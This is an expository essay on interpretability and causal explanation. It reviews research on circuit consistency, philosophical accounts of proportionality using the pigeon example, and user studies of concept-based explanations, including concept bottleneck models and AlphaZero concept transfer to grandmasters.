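Even a faithful circuit may describe only a few examples or include parts that the model uses for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both problems in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They compared circuits of neurons with circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are much larger components.

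For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit S consists of the units that appear in at least half of these lists. Writing Cᵢ for the list from example i, its consistency is

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

This is the share of a typical example's important units that also belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is the fall in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average fall when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated. The two methods of estimating importance were RelP and a version of integrated gradients.

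| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The large components recur from example to example, but removing one task's circuit does about as much damage as removing another's. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons that matter in a typical example belong to the task's circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

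The low reuse is compatible with the 200-neuron result. Li and Subramani's models have at least 229,000 neurons, so each list contains over 22,000, many of which may matter very little. Reuse stayed low even when they took only the top 1%, but that is still over 2,000 neurons. The agreement sentences were also very uniform, which makes it easier for the same neurons to recur.

Different neurons may also play the same role in different examples. A question about Dallas requires neurons for Texas and a question about Oakland requires neurons for California, but in both cases the model has to identify the state. A group of neurons defined by that role could recur across examples even if the individual neurons differ. Li and Subramani did not test such groups, though they suggest a circuit might be better defined as something that varies with the input.

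The circuit found also depends on the method used. For the same task, Li and Subramani's two ways of estimating importance gave neuron circuits that shared only 16% of their combined members. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem when they compared an ordinary transformer with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero, both trained to write steps of logical proofs. The models' ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped a good deal when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when ties were broken at random. Their groups of connections had little in common, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Researchers who hope to learn about ordinary models from sparse ones need to check that the resemblance doesn't come from a rule like this.

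Harradon and colleagues claimed in 2018 only that an arbitrary neuron has no human-level concept behind it. The Dallas circuit doesn't refute that, because Arora and colleagues chose 23 of its 257 neurons for their particularly meaningful descriptions. But one influential neuron in Llama behaves much as its description suggests, and Gao and colleagues trained networks in which such neurons are easier to find. So how readable neurons are depends on the network's design, its training and the task. Even in the readable cases, people did some grouping and naming. The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to draw in full, but it is still easiest to understand as a model with two variables: where the string began and which kind of mark opened it.

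## How much detail should a causal explanation carry?

People may prefer a two-variable account of the quotation-mark circuit only because the circuit's 12 nodes are hard to keep in mind. A reader with a better memory might not need the shorter account.

Philosophers have long debated a general version of this question, usually by asking whether biology or psychology can ever explain an event better than physics. Almost everyone agrees that coarse explanations are easier to find and use. Philosophers disagree about whether these explanations would still have any advantage for someone with a complete theory of physics and unlimited computing power. An engineer with full access to a trained network is already close to that situation.

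### The pigeon and the scarlet target

In the standard example, which Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and nothing else sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that it pecked because the target was scarlet or because the target was red, and most people find "red" the better explanation.

Yablo's reason is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, containing everything the effect needed and nothing else. *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes this precise with a test called screening off, in which x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. Being red screens off being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too, so "scarlet" has too much detail. Being coloured does not screen off being red, because the pigeon would have ignored a green target,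 so "coloured" has too little detail.

Yablo developed the idea to defend the claim that mental states can cause behavior. When someone in pain winces, a neuroscientist could attribute the wince to an exact state of the brain. But if the person would still have winced with the same pain and a slightly different brain state, the pain is more proportional to the wince than the exact brain state is. This argument depends only on what would have changed the wince, not on anyone's memory or computing power.

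### Conditional irrelevance

For Yablo, something out of proportion to an effect does not cause it at all. Woodward, whose what-if account of explanation Harradon and colleagues applied to networks, treats proportionality as one virtue of a causal explanation among several. In a version from 2010, he required an explanation to give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and no other information. The result depends on all the values a variable can take, including the ones that did not occur:

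| Variable | Values | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet or not | scarlet; any other colour | inaccurate, because the pigeon also pecks at crimson |
| Exact shade | scarlet; crimson; cyan; lime; and so on | accurate, but separates shades that have the same effect |
| Red or not | red; any other colour | accurate, with no needless distinctions |

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, drops the ban on extra information and asks how fully an explanation captures what the effect depends on. By that standard, the exact shade is as good a variable as "red or not". His case for coarse explanations now relies on conditional irrelevance, which holds when the coarse variable affects the outcome and, once its value is fixed, further detail makes no difference. In the notation of interventions,

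P(effect | do(coarse value), do(fine value)) = P(effect | do(coarse value))

for every fine value compatible with the coarse one. Once we know that the target is red, the shade doesn't matter. Woodward gives a scientific example in a comment on *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a blog post by David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo. The temperature and pressure of a thin gas capture virtually everything about its molecules that matters to its other large-scale properties.

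This would be true even for a reader who could follow every molecule, so it is a fact about the gas rather than about human limits. But it shows only that the coarse explanation loses nothing, not that the fine one is worse.

Woodward also argues that an explanation has to show what an outcome depends on, and that it isn't enough for the outcome to follow in principle from a theory. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that governs electrons, yet said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. Understanding it required another theory, by Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer, that connected superconductivity to the factors it depends on.

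A file of weights is in some ways like Feynman's theory, because it determines the answers but nobody can see them just by reading it. Unlike with Feynman's theory, an engineer can work out any single answer by running the network, but still doesn't know the patterns across many runs, such as that no change to the legs stops a detection.

### Too little abstraction or too much

Franklin-Hall argues that these standards can't pick out the explanations that scientists actually give, because we are free to choose the variables. We can compare scarlet with cyan alone instead of with every other colour. The pigeon always pecks at scarlet and never at cyan, so this variable meets the 2010 definition perfectly, and the definition gives no reason to prefer "red". The same approach works in almost any case. To explain a car crash, we can contrast the car's actual speed of 50 mph with 20 mph, and never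 mention that any speed above 30 mph would have caused it.

A good variable doesn't need to cover every way in which the effect could have come about, so "scarlet or cyan" can't be faulted just for omitting cases. A pigeon might also peck because someone offers it food, tickles its chin or stimulates its brain, but nobody would accept "red target or food or tickling or electrical stimulation" as an explanation of this peck. Similarly, ecologists explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, not by "foxes or a flood or hunters or influenza or an earthquake".

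Franklin-Hall then considers whether requiring stability could keep the explanation from becoming so broad. A causal relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. The long list is less stable than "red" because each item has its own requirements. For example, a red target needs light, and the smell of food may need moving air. But we can write those requirements into the variable, such as "a red target in good light, or food in moving air". The resulting variable covers every case and never fails, but we learn little more from it than that the pigeon pecked because conditions were right for pecking.

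Franklin-Hall concludes that the account needs some limit on the choice of variables. It could treat some variables as more natural than others, but it is hard to tell which ones are without simply copying scientists' choices. It could instead appeal to human interests, for example by preferring variables that people can manipulate, but then the preference for coarse explanations would partly depend on those interests.

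### Neither too detailed nor too abstract

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the what-if account does not need such a limit. On that account, an explanation should identify changes that would have prevented the outcome. The explanation "red rather than any other colour" includes everything in "scarlet rather than cyan", because cyan is one of the other colours, and it covers many more changes.

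If a pigeon pecks at a red target and we learn that the cause was "red", we know that changing only the target's colour would have prevented the peck. We can't conclude this from "red or food or tickling", because someone might have been tickling the pigeon, in which case it would have pecked whatever the target's colour.

Blanchard traces the difference to whether the merged possibilities are alternatives. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson, so making it cyan rules out both. But someone can tickle a pigeon while it looks at a red target, so changing the colour doesn't rule out the tickling. We lose nothing that matters by merging alternatives that have the same effect, but if we merge independent circumstances, we no longer know which of them had to change.

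Suppose Suzy breaks a window with a rock thrown at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than the exact speed. "A fast rock or a bomb" is worse than "a fast rock", because it wrongly suggests that stopping a bomb might have saved the window. Blanchard applies this only to single events. When someone asks why pigeons peck in general, a list of alternative causes is a good answer.

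*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* objects that the distinction depends on wording. If we replace "tickling" with "tickling without a red target", the alternative becomes incompatible with red. But this doesn't seem to remove the difference, because making the target cyan rules out crimson but doesn't determine whether anyone is tickling the pigeon.

The paper's answer is that proportionality depends on which possibilities we consider. If tickling is among them, "red or tickled" is the more proportional variable. In the original story, we assume that nobody is doing anything else to the pigeon.

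### Measuring proportionality

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, turn proportionality into a number. For a cause X and an effect Y, they calculate how uncertain we remain about the effect once we know the cause, H(Y|X), and how uncertain we remain about the cause once we know the effect, H(X|Y). They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and they consider interventions on X so that mere correlations don't count. Dividing by the total uncertainty about both variables gives a score that we can call the mismatch:

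mismatch = [H(Y|X) + H(X|Y)] / H(X, Y)

A score of 0 means perfect proportionality. They also calculate the cause's specificity, which is the share of the uncertainty about the effect that knowing the cause removes:

specificity = [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(Y)

Suppose the pigeon sees scarlet, crimson, cyan and lime targets equally often. It pecks half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit.

| Cause variable | H(Y\|X) | H(X\|Y) | Mismatch | Specificity |
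|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shade | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red or not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Coloured or not | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Red or not" is the most proportional variable, but the exact shade predicts pecking just as well. Gebharter and Eronen show that a coarse variable can never predict an effect better than the fine one, because the fine variable fixes the coarse one's value and the coarse one therefore adds no information about the effect. In one of their examples, the coarse variable is slightly more proportional than the fine one (a mismatch of 0.915 against 0.931) but less specific (0.158 against 0.195).

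On the what-if account, an explanation is better the more it shows about how the effect would have varied. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that specificity is what makes an explanation better, and that a coarse explanation is at best as good as a fine one. The two are equally good when conditional irrelevance holds, meaning that the finer details make no further difference to the effect once the coarse state is fixed. This condition fails easily. For instance, a mental state might lead to another with probability 0.7 when one brain state realises it and 0.69 when a different one does. They expect such small differences to be common in the brain. Their comparison leaves out practical advantages, such as being easier to grasp or compute.

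*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a coarse causal statement can be more informative than a fine one. If being red or not determines whether the pigeon pecks, then scarlet and cyan have different effects, and so do crimson and lime. The difference between scarlet and cyan, however, implies nothing about red in general. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing which pigeons each explanation rules out. "Because it was red" rules out a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet, which "because it was scarlet" does not. "Because it was coloured" would rule out even more pigeons, but it is false of this one.

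These results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Gebharter and Eronen compare what we learn from the value of each variable, and anyone who knows the exact shade also knows whether it is red. The argument about pigeons is about short statements. A complete table of every shade and its effect would contain as much information as the statement about red. So a coarse explanation can be better in itself than a fine one of similar length, but it contains nothing that a complete neuron-level model lacks. Its advantage over the complete model, as Woodward describes, is that it displays the pattern.

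### Merging states that have the same effect

Causal feature learning is a machine-learning method for constructing coarse variables. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues developed it for problems such as finding what in a picture makes a self-driving car stop, starting from the pixels. The rule is to merge two low-level states x₁ and x₂ exactly when they have the same effect:

P(Y = y | do(x₁)) = P(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y

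For the pigeon, we could start with hue as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. Every red hue leads to pecking and no other hue does, so the rule merges the angles into two groups, red and not red.

*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* shows that this amounts to Yablo's idea. The proportional variable is the coarsest one whose values each have a single definite effect. "Scarlet" is too fine because we could merge it with crimson, while "not scarlet" is too coarse because it includes both crimson and cyan, which have different effects. Causal abstraction allows merging under much the same condition. In an example from *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), several doses of aspirin between 300 and 600 mg can count as "took aspirin" if they lead to the same outcomes.

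Many everyday variables probably don't meet this condition, as *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues. Suppose X is the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y is the average of Y₁ and Y₂, where X₁ affects Y₁ but Y₂ affects X₂. Raising X through X₁ changes Y, but raising X by the same amount through X₂ doesn't. So we can't say what raising X does to Y without saying how we raise X.

### A head, its pose and a person's outline

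In the two-neuron detector, a head adds 2 points to the score and legs add 1. Suppose the network reports a pedestrian when the score reaches some threshold. If we merge the pictures that have the same result, we get a different variable for each question:

| What we want to explain | Proportional variable |
|---|---|
| The exact score | head and legs, recorded separately |
| A report with a threshold of 3 | whole figure in view or not |
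| A report with a threshold of 2 | head in view or not |
| A report with a threshold of 1 | any body part in view or not |

The explanation "A head was present" is proportional only when the threshold is 2, because then the legs make no difference once we know whether there is a head. The neurons r₁ and r₂ and the weights that produce the score are the same in every row.

Single neurons do badly on this test because they can group together pictures with different results and separate pictures with the same result, not because they are too detailed. With a threshold of 2, the network reports a head alone but not legs alone, although r₁ is 1 for both. It also reports a head with legs, for which r₁ is 2. The two neurons together determine the result, but like the exact shade of the target, they include more detail than the result depends on.

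Blanchard's distinction matters when the threshold is 1, because heads and legs can appear independently, like red targets and tickling. If a picture shows only legs, "legs were in view" explains the report better than "a head or legs were in view", which suggests that removing a head might have made a difference. For someone who wants to know how the detector works in general, "any body part" is the right answer.

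A head can't face left and right at once, so its poses are alternatives. If they all have the same effect, we can merge them into "a head" without loss. InceptionV1 does something similar when its neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed a neuron that responds to both.

In a real pedestrian detector, different head poses may have different effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of detection is 95% for a head facing the camera, 94% for a head in profile and 60% for a head bowed under a hood. "A head was present" then has no single effect, and its average effect depends on which poses are common in the pictures. An engineer who asks why the network missed someone in a hood needs a variable that distinguishes these cases.

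If the network responds to anything with a person's outline, the coarser variable "a person's outline was present" explains a detection better than "a head was present". Every fully visible pedestrian has such an outline, but a coat and hat on a stand might too. If the network responds to the stand just as it does to a person, then a head makes no further difference once the outline is present, and "a head was present" is more specific than the detection required. An engineer can test this by showing the network the outline without a head.

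Proportionality only helps us choose between coarser and finer descriptions of the same thing. Yablo warns against requiring a cause to screen off every rival, including events between the cause and the effect. In a network, the last layer before the output would screen off everything earlier, so no head could count as a cause. The requirement is too strict even without such a chain, because if each candidate has a 50% chance of screening off any other, there is an 82% chance that none of three candidates would qualify.

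### How much detail can we give up?

Under the strict merging rule, the one-point difference between a head facing the camera and a head in profile is enough to keep them separate. Kinney and Lombrozo think people often accept the small loss of detail that comes from merging such similar cases. Suppose one brand of cigarettes is slightly more likely to cause lung cancer than the others. Someone who wants to avoid cancer still has good reason to think only in terms of smoking or not smoking, because the brand would not change the decision.

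Kinney proposed testing such cases by asking how much a person would pay to learn the value of each variable before choosing what to do. If the person would pay no more for the fine variable than for the coarse one, the extra detail has no value for that decision. An engineer deciding whether a detector is safe to release could probably ignore the difference between 95% and 94%, but not the drop to 60%.

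In reply, Woodward agrees that people often trade detail against other goals, but doubts that there is one correct standard for doing so. He distinguishes these trade-offs from the gas example, where temperature and pressure leave out almost nothing that matters. Human interests therefore affect the choice of level when the coarse variable leaves out something that matters, but otherwise affect only the choice of what to explain.

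### Pluralism about levels

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these levels as the real one. One neuroscientist may treat a brain cell's firing as a single step, while another may explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. The level that matters most depends on the researcher's aim, and the best way to divide a network into parts for controlling its outputs may differ from the best way for detecting deception.

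Williams and colleagues apply this to feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. For a pluralist, a single feature for heads and a set of features for different head poses may both be useful, for different questions. Researchers tend to see splitting as a fault because they assume that only one set of features can be correct.

Even under pluralism, some decompositions are unacceptable. Once an engineer has chosen an outcome to explain and a range of pictures, the strict merging rule gives a single answer. Some features are misleading at any level of detail, such as the "head" feature that stays inactive for a cyclist in a helmet because of absorption.

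## Do explanations in human concepts help people, and do they fit the network?

A variable can have the right amount of detail and still mean nothing to the person who asked for the explanation. Harradon and colleagues wanted explanations to use concepts that people already have, such as heads. This makes sense if such explanations help people and the network computes something close to those concepts. User studies of the first assumption have had mixed results, and the second is more controversial.

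### What people want from an explanation

Harradon and colleagues set three criteria for concepts, in addition to their two formal conditions. The concepts should be few, so that a person has little to investigate. They should be interpretable, which for pictures means that each is active in connected areas with consistent visual features. Together, they should contain all the information the network needs for its task.

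The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. Miller found that their explanations are contrastive, meaning that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. The explanations are also selective, giving one or two of the many causes.

The contrast can change which concept matters. If an engineer asks why a network reported a pedestrian rather than an empty street, the head may be a good answer. If the engineer asks why it reported a pedestrian rather than a cyclist, the head is probably irrelevant because cyclists have heads too. The absence of a bicycle may matter more. The 2018 criteria don't mention contrasts.

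Selective explanations fit the demand for few concepts, but a network may need a long list of concepts to recognise pedestrians. A causal model can meet the demand for sufficient concepts by containing the whole list, while each answer uses only part of it.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarises further findings from psychology. People prefer explanations that are simple and probable, and can hold about seven items in mind at once. An item can be a group, so the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A concept such as "head" could group a large set of neurons in the same way. Shorter explanations aren't always better, though. In one study the paper cites, people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked.

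### How size affects speed and accuracy

Lage and colleagues tested how much harder longer explanations are to use. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, which included passing practice questions. Participants answered questions using rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens. Under a typical rule, an alien who was grumpy on a rainy day might want dairy or vegetables. Because the aliens were fictional, participants had to rely on the rules rather than prior knowledge.

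The table gives the estimated extra time per correct answer, in seconds.

| Addition to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's result | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The longest explanation had only ten lines, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people would cope with a circuit of 200 neurons.

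People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when its content was written out inside the rules. This is a reason to prefer familiar concepts such as "head", which people don't have to look up.

The hardest questions were about whether a change to the alien's situation would change the answer. In most of the experiments, people took significantly longer to answer these than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Yet on Woodward's account, an explanation should answer these what-if questions.

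### Helping people to decide

A concept bottleneck model is a network built to first estimate whether each human concept on a fixed list is present, and then compute its answer from those estimates alone. A user can intervene on a concept variable by correcting its estimate, and see how the answer changes.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether this helps people. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 participants judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong, and received one of four levels of help. The table gives the share of correct answers.

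| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Adding the concepts did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy in either study, compared with showing the model's answer alone. The concepts did help with some of the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

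About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which was better than with the answer alone by a margin that was only just statistically significant. Those who made changes may have been more motivated, although the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use them. A striped chest is usually visible, but whether an email creates time pressure is partly a matter of opinion.

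These studies measured how well people classified emails and birds, not how well they understood the model. A list of concepts could help someone classify a bird just by reminding them to look at its chest.

### Helping people to predict the model

A more direct test of understanding is whether people can predict what a model will do. In *ConSim* (2025), a participant, either a person or a language model, first learns which concepts matter to a classifier, then studies examples with the classifier's answers, and finally predicts its answers to new examples. The score is the share of correct predictions.

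*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports a prediction test on two text classifiers, one for beer reviews and one for news. With the paper's concept explanations, people correctly inferred the classifier's answer 98.3% of the time for beer and 86.7% for news. With an older concept-based method, they scored 83.3% and 78.3%. People did better with either method than with no explanation. An explanation that lists the concepts behind an answer may reveal that answer, so these scores don't necessarily show that people could predict the classifier's answer for a new text without an explanation.

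People may also learn by experimenting. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), nearly 75% of the changes lay users made to the accurate models involved switching a concept on or off, apparently to find out how the models worked. The paper warns that relying on users to do this may be impractical, because they have to think of the right experiments themselves.

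### Good generalisations and systematic mistakes

People don't always recognise a good concept when they see one. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For each photograph, participants saw five snippets from other pictures that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised. If the photograph showed someone walking on the tracks, the snippets might match exactly or differ in various ways:

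| What the snippets showed | Average rating out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

(The ratings are averages over six kinds of scene.)

The concept in the second row is arguably the best, because being on the tracks is dangerous whatever the person is doing. It is also the most proportional cause of a danger warning. Yet participants rated it below the exact match and no higher than snippets that all showed the same wrong action. They did notice when the snippets showed the person in the wrong position. The study had a small sample and measured ratings rather than predictions, but it suggests that asking people which concepts they like is a poor way to choose the level of detail.

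In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Freiesleben and König (2023) object more generally to choosing explanations because people find them intuitive. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. If a network reports a pedestrian because of the pavement, "there was a head" justifies the report but doesn't explain it.

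### Why a network might not have human concepts

Freiesleben and König also doubt that networks learn human concepts at all. People share concepts partly because they need to talk to one another, and they use the same concepts for many different tasks. An image classifier needs to do neither. If a shortcut is enough to sort its training pictures correctly, nothing in the training pushes it towards the concept a person would use.

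They add two arguments about neurons. Some training methods, such as dropout, switch off neurons at random, so the network tends to spread information out instead of relying too much on any one neuron. Ablating a neuron that seems to represent wings may also hardly affect how a network classifies birds. Neither argument rules out a concept that is spread over many neurons. The second also doesn't hold for every network, since VGG-16 recognised ski resorts poorly without four of its units.

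Further evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a network give the wrong answer. Freiesleben and König cite research indicating that networks use features that people ignore. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a trained network mistook them for another class, then relabelled them with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a second network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary pictures much better than chance, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that distinguish the classes. This shows that networks can use features that have no human names, though they may also use features that people recognise.

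But chess provides evidence that human concepts can fit a network. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be calculated accurately from its activations. Apparently a network can develop something like a human concept without learning it from people, perhaps because the concept is useful for winning.

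However, Joshi and colleagues point out that reading a concept from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The deeper layers may use something other than these concepts, or they may store the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

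### New words for machine concepts

If a network's concepts differ from ours, we could learn them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for these concepts. They argue that words that survive in a language tend to have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be used, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little.

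A new word could also help researchers avoid reading their own expectations into a network. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

They tried the idea on Gemma, a language model, by adding a word to its vocabulary and training only the vector that represents the word. In two experiments, they used the new word to teach Gemma something that people wanted. For instance, Gemma normally guesses 5 or 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. A word trained to mean "varied" greatly increased that chance.

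A third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma scored its own answers to many requests, and the researchers trained a word to stand for whatever the high-scoring answers had in common. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for an "extremely good" one, with the new word in place of "good". It refused when asked for one that was "extremely not good", and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. Its average scores for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

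So the word revealed something about Gemma's preferences, but people still had to work out its meaning from the answers, and Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether users could learn it. They also accept that new words don't guarantee faithful explanations. They defend new words over longer descriptions in ordinary words by arguing that people would soon tire of describing a house every time they wanted to mention one. By Lage and colleagues' figures, a new concept adds about six seconds to the time a reader takes per question, so a word is worth defining if it comes up often enough.

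### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did test whether people could learn a machine's concepts. They began with positions where AlphaZero preferred one sequence of moves to another. Writing z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ for a layer's activations at step t of the better and worse sequences, they looked for a direction v that satisfies

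minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

At every step, the activation along v must be at least as high in the better sequence as in the worse one. The inequality is reversed for a concept that AlphaZero's plan avoids. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates, keeps most of the coordinates at zero.

Schut and colleagues then removed the 97.6% of candidate concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. They removed 27.1% of the rest because the directions could be rebuilt as well from the activations for human games as from those for AlphaZero's own games.

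Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

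Their combined score went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one position, most players would keep attacking the king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

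The result is encouraging, but the grandmasters may have simply learned to look for strange moves, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues had no comparison group for the grandmasters, although they did compare the weaker version of AlphaZero they taught with a copy trained on random positions. The experiment also doesn't show that AlphaZero chooses its moves because of these directions; to show that, they would have to intervene on the directions.

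### Concepts as what interactions reveal

Joshi and colleagues suggest asking what concepts a researcher can discover through a given set of interactions, which they call affordances. This avoids assuming that a network has either human concepts or a single correct set of its own. For example, two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and a researcher can tell them apart only by bringing a magnet near them.

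Similarly, the concepts we can find in a network depend on what we do to it. If every positive text in a collection is about films and every negative one is about politics, no comparison within that collection can separate sentiment from topic. In the pedestrian case, editing out the head serves the same purpose as the magnet, because it separates the head from the shoulders that usually appear with it.

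On this view, a user who can change only one neuron at a time has too few interactions to isolate the head. Other interactions might reveal something that matters to the network but has no name. Joshi and colleagues accept that people may need new words for it, and they warn that a search limited to structure people find readable could miss what the model depends on.

### Familiar names and faithful units

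Suppose a unit in a pedestrian detector responds to any rounded shape on top of a wider one, and an engineer has named the unit "head".

| Picture | Prediction from "head" | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Person whose surfboard breaks up the outline | pedestrian | nothing |
| Litter bin with a domed lid | nothing | pedestrian |

If 980 of 1,000 street photographs are like the first row and 10 are like each of the others, the "head" explanation correctly predicts the network's output 98% of the time. Users would find it easy to understand and would do well in a test on randomly chosen photographs, but they would be wrong about every pedestrian the detector misses. A useful test has to include photographs on which "head" and the alternative give different predictions.

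The true description is less familiar, but in this case a short phrase conveys it. For a unit that is harder to describe, the engineer might have to collect examples and teach people to recognise it, as Schut and colleagues did with chess positions. That takes effort, and some people may not learn it.

Building a network around human concepts doesn't fully remove the problem, because the network may learn something other than what the concepts' names suggest. In the bird collection that Bogani and colleagues used, the concept labels apply to whole species, so a bird photographed from behind can have the label "striped chest". A network trained on such labels can learn to predict "striped chest" when no stripes are visible, presumably from other signs of the species. Bogani and colleagues avoided this confusion by checking the test pictures' labels by hand.
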